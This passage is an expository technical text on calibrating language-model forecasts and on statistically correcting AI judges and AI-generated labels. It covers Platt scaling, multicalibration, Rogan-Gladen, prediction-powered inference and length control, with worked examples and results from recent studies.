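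The new Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also had better discrimination for all four models, an advantage that has little to do with calibration. Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the stated number, so two questions with the same forecast get the same corrected forecast, and the ranking of questions barely changes. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can correct them differently. A version that did not use the original forecast scored 0.140, better than any of the raw forecasts in the table and about as good as several of the corrected ones. For the weaker models, much of the improvement was therefore available without the model's forecast. The average human forecast scored 0.061, far better than all of them.

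Correction did not always help a model that was already well calibrated. Dai and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3 32B that other developers had trained to forecast. Platt scaling slightly worsened its Brier score, from 0.137 to 0.138. It also raised the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting forecasts into bins, from 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Isotonic regression slightly improved both measures.

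The studies reached different conclusions about whether the probabilities language models state are too extreme or not extreme enough, but they used different models and procedures. A single answer from one model can be too extreme even when a combination of ten is not extreme enough. A user therefore needs to estimate the slope from a record of forecasts made the same way as the ones they want to correct.

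### Errors that depend on the kind of question

One curve for all questions can also hide opposite errors. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system and tested it on ForecastBench, which draws on nine sources, from prediction markets to economic statistics. The system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other time series. Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling gives each source s its own offset δ_s:

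p' = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b + δ_s).

The fit minimizes the log loss plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets. When a source has few cases, changing its offset reduces the log loss only slightly, so the penalty keeps the offset near zero and the source mostly uses the shared curve. When a source has many cases, the reduction can be large enough to outweigh the penalty on a larger offset. Weather developers similarly pooled stations into regions because individual stations had too few cases.

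An offset can correct a source whose probabilities are all too high or all too low. It can't make one source's forecasts more extreme and another's less, because all sources share the slope a. Doing that would take a separate slope for each source, and more data.

The evidence for hierarchical Platt scaling is weak. Murphy ran preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, scored on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). When the system was given the market's or crowd's forecast, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points and the hierarchical version raised it by 0.98. Without that forecast, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80. At an index of 70, a gain of 0.98 would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. With Gemini 3.1 Pro there was no clear overall gain, and Murphy's tests of that model may overstate the benefit, because the data used to fit the correction could include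 forecasts made on other dates for the question being tested.

A correction can also use someone else's forecast of the same event, much as MOS equations use the latest observation at the station. Suppose a prediction market gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance and a language model gives it 55%. If past cases show that moving a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's reduces the error, the combined forecast is 67%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested such combinations on 4,974 questions. The best of its four language models had a Brier score 25% higher than the recalibrated forecasts of markets, crowds and statistical models. Yet adding the language models to those forecasts lowered the forecasts' score by 3.35%. A model with larger errors can still improve a forecast if it tends to differ from that forecast in the direction of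 the actual outcome.

Tiwari and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all questions and another to each source, then mixed the two. With n resolved questions from a source, the source's own weights make up n/(n + 50) of the mixture, which is a sixth at 10 questions, half at 50 and four-fifths at 200. The system leaves the outside forecast unchanged until it has 150 resolved questions from any source, and it waits for 150 suitable past forecasts before it applies isotonic regression. Separate weights by source improved on a single set, but adding the language models helped more. More flexible methods were not detectably better. The choice of curve mattered little with this much data. Recalibrating the outside forecasts alone gave a Brier score of 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling.

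Sometimes users have no label, such as "Polymarket", by which to group similar cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, used a clustering program to find the groups. They studied 14 open models on three tasks: repairing bugs, repairing security flaws and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment. They derived each model's raw confidence from the probabilities it gave to each token, or fragment of text, as it wrote. Many commercial services do not offer access to these probabilities.

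The results depended heavily on the choice of raw score. Most tokens in a revised program are copied or obvious, so averaging their probabilities hides the few uncertain edits that determine whether the revision works. With that average, Platt scaling sometimes gave nearly every revision the same confidence, which doesn't help users tell good revisions from bad ones. Using the lowest token probability worked better. On bug repairs by CodeLlama 70B, corrected confidences based on a score for the whole output never exceeded 44%, so a developer who wanted to accept only revisions with at least a 60% chance of exactly matching the known fix would have accepted none. With the more selective scores and a separate curve for each cluster, corrected confidences reached 73%.

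Lin and colleagues call this method of fitting separate curves local Platt scaling. A program converts each task and its output into a list of numbers that represents their content, groups similar cases, and fits a Platt curve to each group. A new case gets the curve of the group it falls into. If it fits no group, it gets either the overall curve or no correction. The minimum group size was 50 to 150 cases, depending on the setting, and training sets of 1,600 to 1,900 cases usually yielded 3 to 13 groups.

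Local curves helped most where the cases varied most. In the code-review task, they cut CodeLlama 7B's calibration error from 25 percentage points to 10 on whether a revision brought the code closer to the correct version. In bug repair, a single curve already brought the error for the best score below about 8 points, and local curves usually removed only another one to four. The bugs all broke fixed rules that a program can check, whereas reviewers can ask for almost anything. The code-review test cases also differed from the training cases, so the single curve fit them poorly.

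These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the clustering settings that performed best on the test cases. They found that 20 to 40% of the test set, or 180 to 360 cases, was enough to choose nearly the same settings. But a user with that many checked cases from the new context could also refit a single curve to them, and comparing the clusters with that curve would be a stricter test of whether the clusters help.

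### Groups that overlap

Sources and clusters put each case into exactly one group, but the groups that matter often overlap. A forecast can be about politics, about Europe and about an event six months away, and its error may depend on all three. Multicalibration requires a system's probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. For each group g and each level of stated probability v, the condition is

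|average of (y − p) over cases in g with p near v| ≤ α,

where y is the outcome coded 1 or 0, p is the forecast and α is the largest gap the user will tolerate. In practice the user also ignores combinations with too few cases to measure.

A simple loop can reach this condition:

1. Sort the forecasts into levels, for example ten bins.
2. For each group and level, compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened.
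3. Where the gap is larger than α, add it to every forecast in that group and level.
4. Sort the forecasts again and repeat until no large gap remains.

An invented example shows why one pass is not enough. A model has said 70% on 400 questions, half about politics and half about other subjects. Half of each kind have a distant deadline and half a near one. In the political questions, the events happened 50% of the time when the deadline was distant and 70% when it was near. In the other questions, they happened 70% of the time when the deadline was distant and 90% when it was near. Overall, 70% of the events happened, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

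Among political questions, though, only 60% of the forecasts came true, so the loop lowers those forecasts to 60% and raises the rest to 80%. It then checks deadlines at each new level. Of the forecasts now at 60%, half of those with distant deadlines came true and 70% of those with near deadlines did, so the loop moves them to 50% and 70%. The same check moves the forecasts at 80% to 70% and 90%. The forecasts in all four groups now match how often they came true, and the Brier score has fallen from 0.21 to 0.19.

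The loop has to stop eventually. Adding a gap of Δ to the stated probabilities for a share w of the cases lowers the Brier score on the record by wΔ², and the score can't go below zero. If the loop ignores combinations with under 1% of cases and gaps under five percentage points, each step lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. Starting from a score of 0.14, the loop can take at most 5,600 steps, though this limit is a poor guide to how many steps a real record would need.

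The amount of data needed is the harder limit. Measuring a frequency near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 cases. Twenty groups and ten levels make 200 combinations, which need 20,000 entries. If each case belongs to four groups, it supplies four entries, so the user needs about 5,000 checked cases, and more if they are spread unevenly. If a group makes up 2% of all cases, the user would need 50,000 cases to get 100 at each of its ten levels. Even if a system were perfectly calibrated everywhere, chance would produce a gap of more than two standard errors in about ten of the 200 combinations, and correcting those would add errors. A user should therefore fit the corrections on one part of the record and check them on another.

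Whether multicalibration beats a simpler fit depends on how much the error differs between groups. Lin and colleagues got large gains from local curves in the varied code-review task but small ones in bug repair, and Tiwari and colleagues gained little from weights specific to each source. Both studies used separate groups, not overlapping ones, so they are only indirect evidence about multicalibration. A cautious user would fit one curve first, check it within a few groups chosen in advance, and add a correction for a group only if the gap reappears in new cases.

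The user may not know which groups to list. In a bias bounty, an organizer pays outsiders to find them, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group and a replacement for the system's outputs on that group. For example, someone who follows local elections might submit the rule "elections in towns of under 50,000 people" with a Platt curve fitted to past results. The organizer tests the submission on cases that participants can't see. If it reduces the error by more than a set amount, the organizer pays the participant and updates the system to use the new forecast for that group and the old one for everything else.

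Such a scheme doesn't require retraining the underlying model, so an organization that only buys access to the model could run it. Where groups overlap, a later patch may improve the overall score but worsen a group that an earlier participant had fixed. The organizer can recheck the earlier groups after each change and restore the previous version for any that lost accuracy. As in multicalibration, the number of patches is limited. If each must lower the overall Brier score by at least 0.001, a system that starts at 0.14 can accept no more than 140.

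That threshold also excludes patches that help only small groups. Halving a Brier score of 0.2 for a group with 0.5% of the cases lowers the overall score by only 0.0005. To protect such groups, the organizer of a bounty needs to reward improvement within the group and collect enough hidden cases from it to measure that improvement. Hidden cases also become less reliable with repeated use, because people who can submit hundreds of patches and see which ones pass will eventually find some that match the quirks of those particular cases. The organizer therefore has to limit submissions or keep adding new cases.

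### Moving a correction to another domain

Checking cases takes a lot of work, so users will be tempted to fit a correction where answers are plentiful and apply it elsewhere. The AIA Forecaster lost about half its gain from Platt scaling this way. Dai and colleagues applied curves fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Platt scaling raised Qwen3 32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and its calibration error from 10 to 15 percentage points. Isotonic regression also made both worse. Only the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which takes the questions as input, still helped, lowering the Brier score to 0.228.

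Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested the problem more systematically with AI judges. Thirteen language models judged answers in eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summarization and general knowledge, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, in 1,176 transfers. Their main analysis covers 448 transfers with eight small judges. They counted a transfer as harmful if the Brier score in the new domain was worse than with no correction.

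| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted in one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted in one other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
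| Temperature scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transferred better because it has no constant b. If 80% of answers in the first domain are correct, b pulls the corrected probabilities towards 80%, even in a domain where only 30% are correct. The small samples made this worse. Each domain had only 24 cases for fitting, and in a fifth of the Platt fits the slope was almost zero, so those corrections replaced every stated probability with roughly the first domain's accuracy.

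The improvements look large because the judges started out so inaccurate. Their average raw Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Temperature scaling with sixteen local answers brought it to about 0.243. Most of that gain could have come from moving very overconfident probabilities towards 50%, which needs hardly any data and carries little risk when the original probabilities are this poor.

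Results for stronger judges are more relevant to current systems. For four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with an average raw score of 0.299 (where lower is better), Platt scaling from another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Curves from other domains raised its score by 0.052 on average, whereas Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by 0.052 and never did harm. This is only one judge, tested on 40 items per domain, but the pattern makes sense, because a better calibrated model has less room to improve and a borrowed correction can harm it more.

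The difference in the share of correct answers between the two domains was a weak guide to whether a transfer would go badly. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. Afrin and Shihab show why with a simple case. Suppose a judge assigns a 25% probability of being correct to half the answers and 75% to the rest, and both probabilities match the share that are correct. In a second domain, the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. Half of all answers are correct in each domain, yet in the second every stated probability is off by 50 points.

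They also devised a statistical test that can prove a transferred correction is bad. Even with 1,024 checked answers, it detected only 13% of the bad corrections. A user with 16 checked answers from the new domain does better using them to fit a new correction than to test a transferred one.

Unchecked cases from the new domain cannot replace those answers. Two domains could have questions and stated probabilities that look identical, even though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the questions and stated probabilities must give the same corrected probability in both, which will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, if they can assume that similar cases have similar errors. In Afrin and Shihab's data, the texts from different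 domains had so little in common that this weighting changed almost nothing.

A correction fitted on other domains can do further damage when the user applies a fixed rule to the corrected probabilities. Afrin and Shihab considered a user who accepts an answer when the judge's confidence is at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss from the user's decisions rose by more than 40%.

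## Correcting AI graders and AI-made labels

Even when many of an AI judge's verdicts are wrong, users can correct its average with a small human-checked sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides the correction methods into those that model the judge's error rates and those that do not. Both can give a sound estimate for a single system, but they rely on different assumptions, which matter a great deal when a user compares two systems or reuses an old checked sample.

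### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it fails. It therefore passes a fraction q1 of the correct answers and 1 − q0 of the wrong ones:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

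θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, can also correct an AI judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity), and it passes 60% of a system's answers overall. The estimated share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge passes 45 of them and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, which gives the observed 60 passes.

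The formula can also give impossible values. If the same judge passed only 25% of the answers, the estimate would be −8%. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 should pass about 30% of answers even if all of them are wrong, so a pass rate of 25% means that chance played a part or the true specificity is above 0.7.

This method's main advantage is that a user can apply the same error rates to systems of different quality. If 90% of a second system's answers are correct, the judge passes 84% of them, and the formula converts that 84% back to 90%. Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation by holding the true share of correct answers at 50% in the new data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the checked sample. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed centred on the true share, unlike the other corrections they tried. The method requires the judge to be equally likely to pass a correct answer whichever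 system wrote it and however long it is.

The same approach works with more than two grades, but it requires knowing how likely the AI is to give each grade for each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated the grading of 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The judge put about 312 papers in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and a correction based on 200 checked papers reduced the figure to about 265. The correction also made the estimate for that grade vary about five times as much between simulations.

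### How wide the interval should be

A confidence interval around a corrected average has to allow for two sources of chance, the answers the judge happened to grade and the answers people happened to check. Lee and colleagues use the approximation

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the checked sample. Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. In the example above, with 10,000 AI-graded answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus nine points. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% plus or minus one point.

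In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treated people's votes as the truth. For six models, 95% to 99% of the intervals contained the true win rate, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

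Small samples need an adjustment. If people check 20 wrong answers and the judge marked all of them wrong, the estimated specificity is 100% and its term in the variance is zero, as if the user knew that the judge never marks a wrong answer correct. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to each count, which makes the specificity 21/22, or about 95%.

They also found that checking equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is often wasteful. When the judge is fairly accurate, the shortest interval comes from checking about (1/p − 1)√k wrong answers for each correct one, where p is the share of the system's answers that the judge passes and k is the judge's error rate on wrong answers divided by its error rate on correct ones. For the judge in the example, k is 3, so if it passed 40% of a system's answers, the best split of 200 checks would be about 144 wrong answers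 and 56 correct ones. To aim for this split, a user needs a way to find wrong answers before paying people to check them, such as an archive of graded work.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference does not need the judge's error rates. It takes the average of the human labels and adjusts it with the AI labels:

estimate = human mean + λ × (AI mean on unchecked items − AI mean on checked items).

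Setting λ = 1 gives the simple method of subtracting the judge's average error on the checked sample. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) choose λ from the data. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of the original method: an inaccurate predictor could make the interval wider than one from the human labels alone, and the calculations were impractical for many regressions.

For an average, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out, the best value is

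λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f),

where n is now the number of checked items, N the number of unchecked ones, Y the human label and f the AI label. The second factor is the slope of a regression of human labels on AI labels, the same calculation weather services use to correct a temperature forecast.

Suppose people check 200 answers and find 100 correct. The judge passed 90 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones, which is 60% of the sample. It passes only 57% of the 10,000 unchecked answers, so the checked sample seems to contain slightly too many good answers, and the human mean of 50% is probably a little high. Among the checked answers, 75% of those the judge passed were correct, compared with 12.5% of those it failed. The difference between these rates gives a slope of 0.625, and λ is 0.61. PPI++ multiplies λ by the 3-point gap in pass rates and lowers the estimate by the result,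 to 48.2%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate also fits this formula, with λ = 1/(q0 + q1 − 1). The four ways of using the checked sample therefore differ only in how much they adjust for the three-point gap. The margins below use variances estimated from the checked sample.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
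| Human labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | ±6.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 48.2% | ±5.5 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 47.0% | ±6.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 45.0% | ±9.1 |

Prediction-powered inference stays valid with a poor judge because the judge's bias cancels. Both AI means come from the same judge grading random draws from the same pool, so they are equal on average, however bad the judge is. Adding any fixed multiple λ of their difference to the human-label mean therefore keeps the estimate centred on the truth and changes only its spread. If the judge grades at random, PPI++ sets λ close to zero and relies almost entirely on the human labels. With λ fixed at 1, a judge that is right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers would make the interval about a quarter wider than human labels alone would.

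*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that PPI++ never does worse than ignoring the predictions, but this guarantee holds only for large samples. With a few dozen checked items, λ is a rough estimate. The cancellation also fails if the checked items come from last year's system or from the easiest questions.

### How much human work a judge saves

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Original prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise still. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of the original method. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on each kind of answer, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times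 as wide as those of PPI++. For ratings on a scale, users can do better than PPI++ by estimating the average human score separately for each AI rating, because a straight line may poorly fit the relationship between AI ratings and human scores.

They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as the checked sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval of 76 points is almost useless to an evaluator. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each checked sample would alone give an interval of at most about 26 points, so the AI labels apparently added nothing here. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding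 up to between 1.14 and 1.46, when random guessing gives 1.

With unlimited AI labels, the best possible correction makes each human label as useful as 1/(1 − r²) human labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the worked example r² is 0.375, so 200 human labels are worth at most 320. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case when developers evaluate a new model that is better than the available judges. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and a judge correctly grades 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, r² is 0.26, so the judge saves about a quarter of the human labels. In the paper's tests, the savings were smaller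 than the theoretical limit.

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires a more accurate judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. At 90%, the correction helps only if the true share of correct answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Whether a judge meets it also depends on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini did so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

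### Comparing two systems with one judge

An evaluator who wants to know which of two systems is better could check a separate sample of each system's answers. It is cheaper to measure the judge's error rates on one system and use them for both, which Rogan-Gladen seems to allow. If the rates really are the same, the pass rates of systems A and B differ by

pA − pB = J × (θA − θB), where J = q0 + q1 − 1.

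J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. A judge with J = 0.2 shrinks a true difference of ten points to two, so the evaluator has to multiply the observed difference by five. Fiedler's main point is that this also multiplies any error in the assumption that the two systems share the same rates. If the evaluator uses B's rates to correct A's score, the bias in A's score is

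[θA(q1A − q1B) − (1 − θA)(q0A − q0B)] / JB.

The numerator is A's actual pass rate minus the pass rate A would have if the judge's error rates were the same for A as for B. Suppose both systems are right 70% of the time, and the judge fails 70% of wrong answers from each but passes 90% of B's correct answers and only 85% of A's, perhaps because of A's writing style. The numerator is −3.5 points and JB is 0.6, so A's corrected score is 5.8 points too low. If the judge failed only 30% of wrong answers from each, JB would be 0.2, and the same difference would make A look 17.5 points worse than B. Checking more of B's answers would not help, because the error comes from assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

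Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw a system's reasoning without the letter of its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the checked sample and the rest to test the corrections. To test shared error rates, Fiedler measured the rates only on Qwen's answers, as a company might measure them on its existing system before trying a new one.

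On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
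| PPI++, same number of labels as shared rates | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw pass rates wrongly favored Qwen over Gemma, and the correction with shared error rates made the error much larger. Its intervals for Gemma's lead were far below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. Mistral Large had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With the measured rates, the bias formula gives an error of about −46 points in Gemma's score, which accounts for most of the 52 points by which the corrected score was too low. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with this judge, so the interval ran from a very large lead for Qwen to a very large lead for Gemma.

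PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler attributes these errors to the poor judges. But PPI++ gives little weight to judges this poor, and it overshot by nearly the same amount with both judges. Most of the overshoot probably came from the checked third of the questions, on which Gemma happened to do unusually well compared with Qwen. An unlucky sample of human labels would cause the same problem even without a judge.

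Fiedler proposes reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, the difference with Mistral Large was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), a clear warning. The check was less useful on the mathematics questions, where the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A bias too small to detect in the error rates can therefore still determine the result of a close comparison. Measuring J for both systems also requires checked answers from both, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

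In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw pass rates. A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overstated both systems' accuracy, but by nearly equal amounts, so the raw difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. An evaluator without checked answers could not tell this case from the biology one.

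### Errors in research that uses AI labels

Social scientists face the same problem when they compare groups of texts. Suppose 40% of the sentences in each of two parties' manifestos are about the economy, and an AI labeler finds 90% of them in one party's manifesto but only 70% in the other's. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other sentences in both, it labels 42% of the first party's sentences and 34% of the second's as economic. With 1,000 sentences per party, that difference would be highly significant in a standard test, although the parties do not actually differ. If the labeler has the same error rates for both parties, it shrinks any real difference by the factor J, so the researcher may miss it.

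Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts from this group have this feature more often than texts from that group", once with human labels for all the texts and once with AI labels. They counted a conclusion from the AI labels as wrong if those labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

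The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show. On one task, even some sets of labels with a high accuracy score (a weighted F1 of 93%) led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were most common when the result was close to the threshold for significance, and were no less common on tasks where human labelers agreed with each other.

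Researchers who wanted a particular result could choose among the 18 models and a few prompt wordings to produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and to reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

One correction they tested is design-based supervised learning, a method that Egami and colleagues developed for regressions on AI-labeled text. It replaces each label with a pseudo-label,

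g + (R/π)(Y − g),

where g is the value predicted from the AI label and other features of the text, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the researcher would select that text for checking. Suppose g is 0.6 for a group of similar texts and people check a tenth of them. An unchecked text gets 0.6. A checked text gets 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6 if it has the feature and 0.6 − 0.6/0.1 = −5.4 if it does not. These are absurd as individual labels, but each checked text stands for ten. If 80% of the texts really have the feature, the pseudo-labels average 0.6 + (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.8. The researcher then runs the regression on the pseudo-labels.

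Like prediction-powered inference, this method stays valid however wrong g is. It also lets people check difficult texts more often, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and no chance is close to zero. Very small chances produce very large pseudo-labels, which widen the interval.

Baumann and colleagues also tested confidence-driven inference, which sends people more of the texts that the AI probably mislabeled and uses a weight like λ to set how much the AI labels count. When researchers mixed human and AI labels without a correction, 30 to 38% of their tests found differences that the full human labels did not show. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points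 compared with the uncorrected mixture.

The corrections miss real differences mostly because 100 human labels provide so little evidence. Suppose 40% of one group's texts and 50% of another's have some feature. With 50 human labels per group, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in six. Even if the AI labels made each human label worth 1.6, the test would detect it only about one time in four. The uncorrected mixture finds more real differences because it treats thousands of AI labels as correct, but for the same reason it also finds many false ones. Baumann and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying the significance threshold to hold the rate of one kind of error fixed. Using 1,000 human labels alone then gave an overall error rate of about 20%, which was at least as good as any of the corrections.

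Adding AI labels did not help, but this does not contradict the guarantee for PPI++, which applies to large samples and does not cover design-based supervised learning. Baumann and colleagues also used old models, the strongest being GPT-4o, and better labelers should make the corrections more precise. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reached a more favourable result on four sets of short texts. On average, estimates from both design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference were closer to those from the regression on full expert labels than estimates from a small expert sample were. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but varied more between datasets. That study measured how close the estimates were, while Baumann and colleagues counted changes in significance, so an estimate could be closer to the truth and still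 lead to the "wrong" verdict.

A researcher's choice depends on whether a false positive or a missed effect would be worse. Someone announcing a new effect should use human labels alone or a corrected estimate, and accept a wide interval. Baumann and colleagues suggest the uncorrected mixture when missing an effect is the greater danger, as in a replication. But it produces false positives in about a third of cases, so its findings should be treated as tentative and tested with more human labels. All these methods also reproduce any bias in the human labels.

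### Correcting for length and style

Some corrections use no new human labels. They start from a known weakness of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, and try to remove its effect. AlpacaEval, which has an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of a reference model, reports a length-controlled win rate for this reason. In simplified form, it fits a regression to the judge's choices,

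logit(chance that the judge prefers the model) = a + b × (difference in length),

and then calculates the win rate that the regression predicts when the difference in length is zero. The actual version also allows for how hard each instruction is. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a logit of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

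Chatbot Arena's style control works in a similar way, but on human votes. It adds length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, to the regression that ranks the models. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike. The adjustment does not bring a judge closer to human opinion, because the votes already come from people.

Both methods assume that length does not itself make an answer better. If a model's answers are longer because they include a safety warning or a proof step that other answers omit, some of its advantage is real, and the correction removes that part too. The judge's choices alone cannot show how much of b comes from bias toward long answers and how much from those answers being better. The correction can still be useful if developers have been padding answers to score higher with the judge, since it removes most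 of the benefit of padding. But the corrected result is not an estimate of the human win rate, and collecting more AI verdicts will not change that.

A small human-checked sample can help show whether an AI judge favors long answers for their length or because they are better. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting the results for each group and then combining them. If the judge passes 30% of wrong short answers and 50% of wrong long ones, the correction lowers the score for long answers more. If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, long answers keep any advantage that comes from being better. The method needs enough checked answers in each group, and more groups if style matters as well as length.

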